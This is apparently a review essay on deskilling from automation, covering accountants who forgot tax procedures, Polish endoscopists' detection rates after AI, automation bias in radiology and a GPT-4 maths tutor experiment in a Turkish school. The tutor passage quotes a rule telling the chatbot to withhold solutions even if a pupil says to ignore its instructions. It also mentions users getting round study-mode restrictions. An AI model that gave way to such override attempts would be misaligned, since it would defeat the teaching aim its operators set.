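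The accountants also didn't know what had to be done. Amy said of the allocations, "We kind of didn't even know". This is arguably worse than forgetting a method, because people can look up a method they have forgotten but won't look up a step they have never heard of.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. The researchers were studying automation in accounting generally and came across the problem by chance. Only four of the people they interviewed had lost skills themselves, and nobody had tested them before, during or after their years with the program. The AccComp study therefore relies on what people remembered, whereas researchers in Poland could later compare doctors' results before and after AI was introduced. The missing allocations are firmer evidence than anyone's memory of their own skill, since clients and the tax agency noticed the consequences.

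### Why nobody noticed

While the program ran, nobody had much reason to worry. The tax office and the auditors accepted its reports, and Sue said there had been "no danger" because the program worked.

Poor feedback does not explain the loss of skill well. Users could press a key to see the steps behind a calculation, or export a spreadsheet showing how the program reached a figure, and the program's maker ran training courses. But the accountants rarely used the help key, and Amy often stopped paying attention in internal training because the program would apply any new rule anyway. This supports Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by working on it. It does not refute Norman, who wanted feedback that reaches people without their asking.

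### The loop from reliance to more reliance

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". People treat a symptom with a quick remedy and neglect a slower one that would address the cause, as when someone who is always tired drinks coffee but does not sleep more. At AccComp the slow remedy for a tedious, difficult task was to do it attentively until it became easy. The quick one was to leave it to the program. The loop then runs as follows:

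1. The accountants hand the task to the program, which relieves them at once.
2. Nothing goes wrong, so they become complacent.
3. They stop following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with tax law and checking the reports.
4. They forget what they knew and do not learn what is new.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand than before, so they have more reason to rely on the program.

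A second loop involves management. Relying on the program frees time and improves the firm's performance. Managers see these benefits but no harm, so they do not insist on training, and the accountants become even less attentive.

The interviews support the first three steps well, because the accountants described them in detail. The last step is harder to confirm, because the accountants already relied on the program for almost everything and the extra difficulty did not show until the program was gone. They then pleaded for an automatic function in the new system, which is consistent with the loop, but anyone who had lost a labour-saving tool might do the same. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also presented the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. This suggests that the model makes sense to people in the trade, but it is weak evidence that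 the model is true.

### The accountants' part and the managers' part

The accountants were legally responsible for the tax reports but submitted them without checking them. One copied the program's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. They stopped practising the work themselves, and nobody had told them to keep it up. This was not strictly over-reliance, since the program could do everything they asked of it and they accepted no errors.

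Managers had seen some need to preserve expertise, so they appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and was supposed to teach the others. But outside training was optional for everyone else, and nobody assessed their skills. The managers then withdrew the program without fully understanding how much it did. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise with them. The head of the unit, who knew the task well herself, was surprised when an accountant could say only that the numbers in a tax report came from the program.

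Most of the fault lies with the managers. People who never do a task by hand cannot easily tell that their skill is fading, but a manager could have asked each accountant to prepare one report a year without the program. Unlike the managers in Gan and Gan's model, AccComp's managers had not weighed the loss of skill against the program's benefits.

### How the staff recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in the program, so they exported its spreadsheets and worked backwards from the results to the method. They studied the tax rules and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote instructions. AccComp held workshops on example cases and made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory. It also paid the program's maker to help with the hardest cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried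 to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but wanted the whole team to share the knowledge.

Neither paper quantifies the harm these problems caused, so readers can't compare it with the time the software saved over seven years. The withdrawal frustrated the team's accounting manager, but he also thought it might be a good "return to the roots". In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard.

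### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers had predicted such losses years earlier. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance, which concerns decision aids. These are programs that advise professionals on judgements such as how risky an audit client is. Arnold and Sutton wanted to explain why large professional firms had all but abandoned these aids after promoting them in the 1980s. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reviews the evidence for the theory's eight propositions and adds new ones.

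Four propositions concern who relies on an aid, meaning who lets it influence their decision. People with little experience rely on it readily. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, they know the aid well, and it approaches the problem much as they would. The evidence for these propositions is good. An experiment by Hampton (2005) supported all of them except the effect of familiarity with the aid, which it could not test because all participants rated their familiarity as high. Williams (2020) found strong support for all four in more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments.

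The next two propositions are that an aid can mislead novices but help experts. The user has to give the aid the right information and judge whether its answer is plausible. A novice may do both badly, while an expert can use the answer as a second opinion. In a 2004 study of insolvency professionals, Arnold and colleagues found that an aid made novices' judgements more biased and experts' judgements less biased. Seow (2011) found that novices who worked through a system's list of controls missed weaknesses that weren't on the list more often than novices who had to explore for themselves.

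The benefit to experts is less certain. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results are more questionable, which they blame on aids that do not let the user collaborate. They may be right, but the claim that aids help experts becomes very hard to refute if every failure counts as evidence of bad design.

According to the seventh proposition, long use of an aid deskills its users. McCall and colleagues (2008) had some management accountants learn with a computerised knowledge system and others with printed materials. The first group did better while it had the system, but remembered less and performed worse when tested without it several weeks later. Dowling and colleagues (2008) had auditors from several firms do the same task, in which they identified risks by hand. Those whose firms used highly restrictive software, which forces users through fixed steps, did significantly worse.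 The firms may also have differed in their hiring and training, so the second study is weaker evidence than the first that the software caused the difference.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite contrary findings. Sayed found that company-wide planning software did not deskill employees, and Orellana found that workers made up for lost knowledge of the task with greater knowledge of the system. Orellana's result is encouraging about how well people work with the system, but it still implies that they become worse at working without it.

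Sutton and colleagues also count AccComp as support, and write that the accountants fell to the level of "advanced novices". The study can't establish this decline, because the researchers arrived after the program was gone and never observed the accountants' earlier work. Amy also had no earlier skill with the task to lose.

The last proposition is that a profession's knowledge stops growing if its members use the same aids for a long time. Experts who all learn from one system may come to think alike and have less to argue about. This proposition has the least evidence, because it is hard to tell when a field has stalled. The extension adds the opposite possibility, that designing new systems may advance a profession, as when AI finds new relationships in medical research. Because the theory includes both claims, almost any outcome would fit it. Automation may also benefit the public by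 making professional advice affordable to many more people, even if the professions decline.

### What the extension says about design

Most of the new propositions explain how an aid's design could cause these effects. Novices tend to like restrictive systems, but the extension predicts that they will focus on completing the steps and learn little about the problem. They may also overestimate their own ability. In a study by Dowling and Leech (2014), junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could manage without the software.

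For experts, Sutton and colleagues recommend systems that explain their reasoning and require the user to take part in each decision. They warn against letting experts opt out whenever they trust the system. Opting out would save time at first, but experts would do it more and more often until their own skill declined. Professional firms may not welcome this advice, since they buy such systems largely to save time.

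Explanations may help novices if they do not have to ask for them. AccComp's program gave explanations only on request. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, describe a 2023 study by Arnold and colleagues, who found that automatic explanations, visual displays of expert knowledge and a format suited to the user's level could limit deskilling. But much of the extension draws on research into web searches and automatic warning systems, and Sutton and colleagues accept that the findings still need to be tested on decision aids.

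Seethamraju and Hecimovic also interviewed 14 people, most of them partners or managers at audit firms, about AI. The firms believed they could limit deskilling by keeping AI tools optional, restricting them to narrow tasks and training their junior staff. These precautions are sensible, but AccComp's managers had also thought that one trained key user was enough. The firms would have to test their auditors without the tools to find out whether the precautions work.

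### Is it a loss if the skill is obsolete?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing an obsolete skill does no harm, and that keeping it up takes time from learning something more useful. Few drivers with automatic gearboxes, for example, regret that they can't change gear by hand. If AccComp had kept its program, the accountants might have retired without ever missing the skills they had forgotten.

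The accountants were still legally responsible for the figures. A serious error in a tax report can mean higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant, so accountants need to be able to tell whether a figure is right. Their managers could also withdraw the program at any time.

The firm even needed the skill to choose a replacement. A company that never intends to do a task by hand again still needs someone who understands it when buying new software. The accountants told the managers what they wanted from the new system, but could not name all the functions they needed because they did not know what the old one did. Sue recalled that the firm had left out what someone called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation of depreciation differences.

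That person need not be an employee, and AccComp found the missing expertise at the program's maker. But it called the consultants only after its clients had complained, and a firm that depends on a supplier's knowledge is in a weak position to negotiate with it. Training only one accountant was not enough, but training a few thoroughly might have been. Accountants may well no longer need to calculate depreciation by hand, but as long as they have to answer for the reports, they will need to know which differences somebody has to record, and why.

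## Endoscopists in Poland before and after AI

Four medical centres in Poland kept better records than the accounting firm AccComp. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and researchers could use the records to compare how well the same doctors worked without AI before and after its introduction.

The doctors were endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the tube back. The aim is often to find and remove adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer. Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

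The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. But a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, so a lower rate can mean that a doctor is looking less carefully or that the patients are healthier.

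The AI only helps doctors spot growths. It is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, trained on large collections of labelled colonoscopy images and video. During an examination, it analyses the live picture and marks anything that resembles a polyp, which is any growth on the lining of the bowel, whether or not it is an adenoma. The doctor then decides whether each mark is right. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the tube and look behind the folds of the bowel.

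### Detection without AI fell by a fifth

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied centres in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. Each centre began to use a system called ENDO-AID between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a larger trial. After that, the software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

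Nineteen doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared the doctors' examinations from the three months or so before AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

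| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or 21% of its earlier level. That is about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

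The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate before and after AI, 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. They found six cancers before and eight after. If they missed more growths after AI, those growths were probably at an early stage, but these numbers are too small to rule out a more serious loss.

### Did AI cause the fall?

The main comparison is between two periods, and more than the software changed between them. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the free capacity to examine other patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

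Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this extra work, rather than AI, could have left doctors tired or short of time. The study cannot test this because it has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. But the 1,382 examinations were all diagnostic, and the suspension had freed the centres from screening work, so their total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest.

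The change in patients is a bigger problem. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45.4% of them were men, up from 38.0%. Having more men should have raised the detection rate, since doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women. Having younger patients should have lowered it, since the rate was 35.6% among people aged 60 and over and 14.8% among younger people. But a drop of five percentage points in the share of older patients would have lowered the overall rate by only about one point.

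Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age group and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. People who waited months for an examination may well have less urgent complaints than those seen at once.

The results on days with AI give more reason for doubt. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 randomised trials, estimates that ENDO-AID raises the detection rate by 26%. If neither the doctors nor the patients in Poland had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had any AI. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were working less carefully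 even with the software on.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. In many trials, the same doctors work with AI on some patients and without it on others. If using AI makes the doctors worse when they work without it, these trials overstate the software's benefit. AI may have had this effect, but the patients may instead have been healthier, and we can't tell which from the records.

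The fall was also uneven, as the figures for each centre show.

| Centre | Before AI | After, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. The doctors showed the same pattern: the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a decline small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, since anyone chosen for an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three, with or without AI. Perhaps the best endoscopists also had more skill to lose.

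Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop surprised them and pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". All four centres did decline, and only four doctors improved. But the suspension of screening also affected all four centres at once, so consistency does not help to separate the effect of the suspension from that of AI. A comparison group of a few Polish centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped a great deal, but the study did not have one.

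### Lost skill or a change of habit

Osmani also questioned whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They probably couldn't, at least not in the way the accountants forgot depreciation differences over seven years. A change of habit is more plausible. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark the picture may search it less actively, and may keep doing so when the AI is off.

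Some laboratory evidence supports this. Budzyń and colleagues cite Troya and colleagues (2022), who found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and Du-Crow and colleagues (2020), who found that people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Whether a doctor has lost a skill or only stopped using it makes no difference to a patient examined without AI, but it does affect the remedy, because a habit should be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

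Other doctors responded in letters to the journal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably watches for polyps, the doctor can spend more effort on bringing the whole lining into view and judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. This is a sensible account of what could happen, but the Polish figures show little sign of it. If the doctors had been exposing more of the lining, they should have found more adenomas, but they found fewer than before, even with AI on.

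Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in the same set of letters, worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer and are harder to see. The detection rate in the Polish study does not include them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed that the harm might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more thought. They said their study offered hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

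### The follow-up studies

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

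| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was introduced than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors declined and three improved, which looks like ordinary variation.

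The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less than it seems to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so any bad habit the Norwegians formed could have faded. The Norwegian measure also ignores very small polyps, which may be what the Polish doctors missed. Six doctors is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the experienced group allows for a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, perhaps because they took little notice of it. If they did not rely on it, losing it would have affected them little.

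At a Japanese centre, doctors alternated between AI and ordinary examinations for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while the others stayed about the same. This study is closer to the Polish situation and is evidence against a lasting harm, but the doctors' three additional years of experience may have hidden a small one.

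Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Doctors would be unlikely to overlook a growth that large because of a mark elsewhere on the screen, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way the matching had missed.

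*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results as well, doctors who keep switching between working with and without AI may become temporarily less attentive, but a lasting loss of skill looks unlikely so far.

### What AI adds while it is on

The evidence that AI helps during use is much stronger. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites an analysis of trials with more than 30,000 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7% and cut the adenoma miss rate from 35.3% to 16.1%. Detection of advanced growths rose only slightly, from 11.5% to 12.7% of patients.

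*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a large American study in which the Veterans Health Administration gave AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities and left 97 others without it. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second. The earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if using it made their doctors careless when they worked without it. That concern does not apply here, because doctors in the second group had no AI from the programme. The difference between the two changes, about five points, is smaller than in the earlier trials, as one would expect if those trials did exaggerate, but it could also be smaller because doctors in the American study were free to leave the software off.

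The study measured the doctors and the software together, so its result already includes any loss of vigilance. In terms of the earlier formula for errors, the software's added detections outnumbered any that the doctors began to miss. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* adds that even doctors with very high initial detection rates improved, and that the Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities.

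Other trials have been less favourable to AI where doctors were already good. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain in only one subgroup of their 1,356 participants, and it came from tiny adenomas. In a trial of 1,373 people, reported among the conference abstracts in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the adenoma detection rate was 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without it, but doctors found serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients with AI and 6.0% without it. Nobody has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a large European trial is testing this.

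### What clinicians fear

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. Among 124 endoscopists who had used the software in the Veterans study, nearly 78% liked it and only a quarter worried about over-reliance. The two surveys asked different people about different things, and neither shows whether anyone's skill has declined. But doctors who work with a particular tool may find it less threatening than AI in general.

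Trainees face a separate problem, never-skilling, in which they fail to develop the skill in the first place. Calafiore quotes an editorial that calls the software a possible "crutch" that could hide trainees' lack of skill until someone takes it away. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work, though the researchers studied only six.

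### When the software is wrong

Doctors can also be too quick to agree with AI while it is on. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for this tendency, called automation bias, in radiologists reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked after seeing a computer's suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in some cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

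These figures compare wrong advice with right advice. The computer's help accounts for some of the 80%, so the harm from wrong advice, compared with no advice, must be smaller than the drop suggests. The experiment also cannot show how often doctors go wrong in practice, because that depends on how often the software is wrong. It does show that experience only partly protects people from wrong advice.

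Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect, but their results for experts differ. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as normal, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as normal with or without it. That is encouraging, but each group had only three readers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed bad advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

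A doctor's diagnosis can also stay the same while their confidence changes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on trainee radiologists who looked at mammograms again with AI. When they changed their rating, it was often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A trainee who feels surer without having seen anything new is worse at judging their own ability, which is one of the four parts of user sophistication.

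In colonoscopy, false marks seem to do less damage. Half of the surveyed doctors in the Veterans study complained that there were too many, but doctors with AI did not take significantly more samples of harmless tissue than those without it. They apparently dismissed most of the false marks, perhaps because they could move the camera and look again.

### If the machine is better than the doctor

Perhaps doctors should rely on AI even if they lose skill, because it is better than they are. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

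*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of such cases. That earlier comparison was easier to dismiss because the 21 doctors, who solved 19.9%, had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. In the 2026 study, the physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases and still lost by a wide margin.

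In very hard cases like these, a doctor who often overrules the system will do harm. The system gets 83 of every 100 right, so to improve on it, a doctor has to correct more of the 17 wrong diagnoses than they spoil of the 83 right ones. That requires being about five times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one. Few physicians who solve 36% of these cases by themselves could do that by relying on their own opinion. They would do better to look for specific mistakes, such as a test result that the diagnosis does not explain.

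But the objection does not carry over easily to colonoscopy. The colonoscopy trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not, and none tested software alone. Someone has to clean the lining, bring it into view and remove the growth, and the accuracy of the software's marks depends on the picture this person provides. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who held the probe. Five patients are very few, but the result is a reason not to judge AI only on images that someone else has already taken well. Simulated cases have the same limitation, because the system gets every answer and test result on request.

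Doctors also need some unaided skill for when the software is unavailable. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyber-attacks and hospital computer failures. How much skill to preserve depends on how often this happens and whether the work can wait. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy for a week, but not an emergency diagnosis.

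Finally, somebody has to notice if the AI gets worse, or if it keeps missing the same kind of growth in thousands of patients. This does not require every endoscopist to be as good without AI as before. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the software off, and measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. The Polish centres could do this fairly easily, because their software already switched off on certain days.

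## Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

In the autumn of 2023, researchers at a large high school in Turkey randomly chose which classes would have AI, so they could separate its effect from other changes. Nobody could do this for the Polish centres, which introduced AI everywhere at once during a winter when other things changed too. The researchers in Turkey tested two versions, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which gave answers while the other gave hints.

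*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. A scientific journal published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. The pupils then worked on practice problems and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

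The classes differed only in the practice part. The control group had books and notes, as usual. The other two groups also had laptops with a chatbot, GPT Base for one group and GPT Tutor for the other. The main analysis covers 839 pupils and leaves out the honours classes, because the school does not assign pupils to them at random.

### One model, two sets of instructions

GPT Base looked and behaved like ChatGPT. Its hidden instructions included the problem the pupil was working on and told it to tutor them, but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully". A pupil who asked for the answer usually got it.

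GPT Tutor had much longer instructions. They told it to:

- ask to see the pupil's work before offering any help;
- start with as little information as possible, and add more if the pupil still struggled;
- never give the full solution, even if the pupil told it to ignore its instructions;
- confirm whether an answer was right, and ask pupils who had found it without guidance to explain how.

Teachers also wrote notes for each problem, with the correct solution and common mistakes. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, so the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. According to the notes, if a pupil had made no progress, GPT Tutor was supposed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a pupil gave the slope as 2, it was supposed to warn them that they could not read the slope directly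 from the equation in that form.

GPT Tutor therefore had two advantages: it had the correct answers, and it withheld them from students. GPT-4 was not good at this kind of maths. When the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

### Practice marks rose and exam marks did not

The table shows the average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

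| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

In practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

The harm looks real, but its size is uncertain. The 17% loss is relative to a low average score and amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 marks. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11%.

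GPT Tutor prevented this harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those who had only books and notes. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2, both small compared with the rise of 36 marks during practice. Teachers had prepared notes for every problem, so GPT Tutor also took more work to reach the same exam result.

Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice marks would have concluded that the weaker pupils were catching up.

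### Copied answers or wrong answers

Bastani and colleagues categorised the first message that each pupil sent about each problem. In the first session, 38% of those sent to GPT Base simply repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the question, 36% asked for the answer and only 9% asked for help. The pupils had some reason to ask for answers, because the practice problems counted towards their grades.

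Pupils with GPT Tutor also began by pasting in questions, but changed their approach over the term. In the fourth session, they proposed an answer in 24% of their first messages, asked for help in 22% and repeated the question in 13%. They also spent 13% more time with their chatbot than the GPT Base group did. Some of this may have been guessing rather than hard thinking, because GPT Tutor confirmed correct answers and a pupil could submit guesses until one was right. Such guessing may explain part of the rise in practice marks.

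GPT Base's wrong answers could also have caused the drop in exam marks, by teaching pupils the wrong method. To test this, the researchers checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems when GPT Base had often made mistakes on the matching practice problems. Its reasoning errors lowered practice marks sharply but had no detectable effect on exam marks. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much, although pupils should have been able to spot them. Both findings suggest that pupils copied the answers without reading them closely.

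Copying is still the likelier main cause of the lower exam marks, but GPT Base's wrong answers may have contributed. The evidence against this is weaker than it first looks. Its arithmetic errors were associated with slightly lower exam marks, though the link fell just short of statistical significance. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks, which could be due to chance.

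If copying was the main cause, a better model would not solve the problem. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, so a pupil who copies from one will get higher practice marks and have even less reason to check the working.

### What pupils thought they had learned

After each exam, the pupils rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse than the control group, although they had, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when their results were no better. Junior auditors seem to make the same mistake when they overrate themselves because their software makes the work easy.

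The researchers also asked pupils how many minutes of exam time they would give up for help from AI. Pupils who had used GPT Base offered about two minutes more than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered nearly four minutes more. AI would have helped them during the exam, so the offer was sensible if they wanted a higher mark, but it is weak evidence of what they had learned.

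The pupils had heard the topic explained in class and were supposed to master it through practice, so the GPT Base group's shortfall is closer to never-skilling than to losing an old skill, as the Polish doctors may have done. The shortfall may also have been temporary, because the exam came straight after the practice and nobody tested the pupils again months later.

### Hints outside the classroom

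GPT Tutor was used under unusually favourable conditions, because a teacher and another member of staff were in each classroom to make sure that pupils opened no other website. At home, a pupil who is tired of hints can open another chatbot that gives the answer, which also limits the study modes that AI companies now offer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users got round such restrictions, and other work suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners.

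The researchers therefore tried leaving the answers available and telling people what they would lose by taking them. In August 2026 they recruited 704 adults in the United Kingdom, with an average age of 39, to practise fractions online. Each person solved ten problems, saw the correct solution after each one, then took a test of six new problems without AI. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if explicitly asked.

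The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions. One group had no AI and another had the assistant alone. A third group had the assistant and received feedback after every problem, in three short parts: how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding in later problems. A bar showed who had done the work, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback did not tell anyone to ask for less help.

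A fourth group received points instead of feedback. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points did not affect their pay. The fifth group received both feedback and points.

| Condition | Problems on which people took the complete answer | Correct during practice | Correct in the test without AI |
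|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant alone | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for complete answers and improved test results. With feedback, 38% of people asked for at least one complete answer, about the same share as with the assistant alone. But after taking one complete answer, people with feedback took the next one as well in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for people without it.

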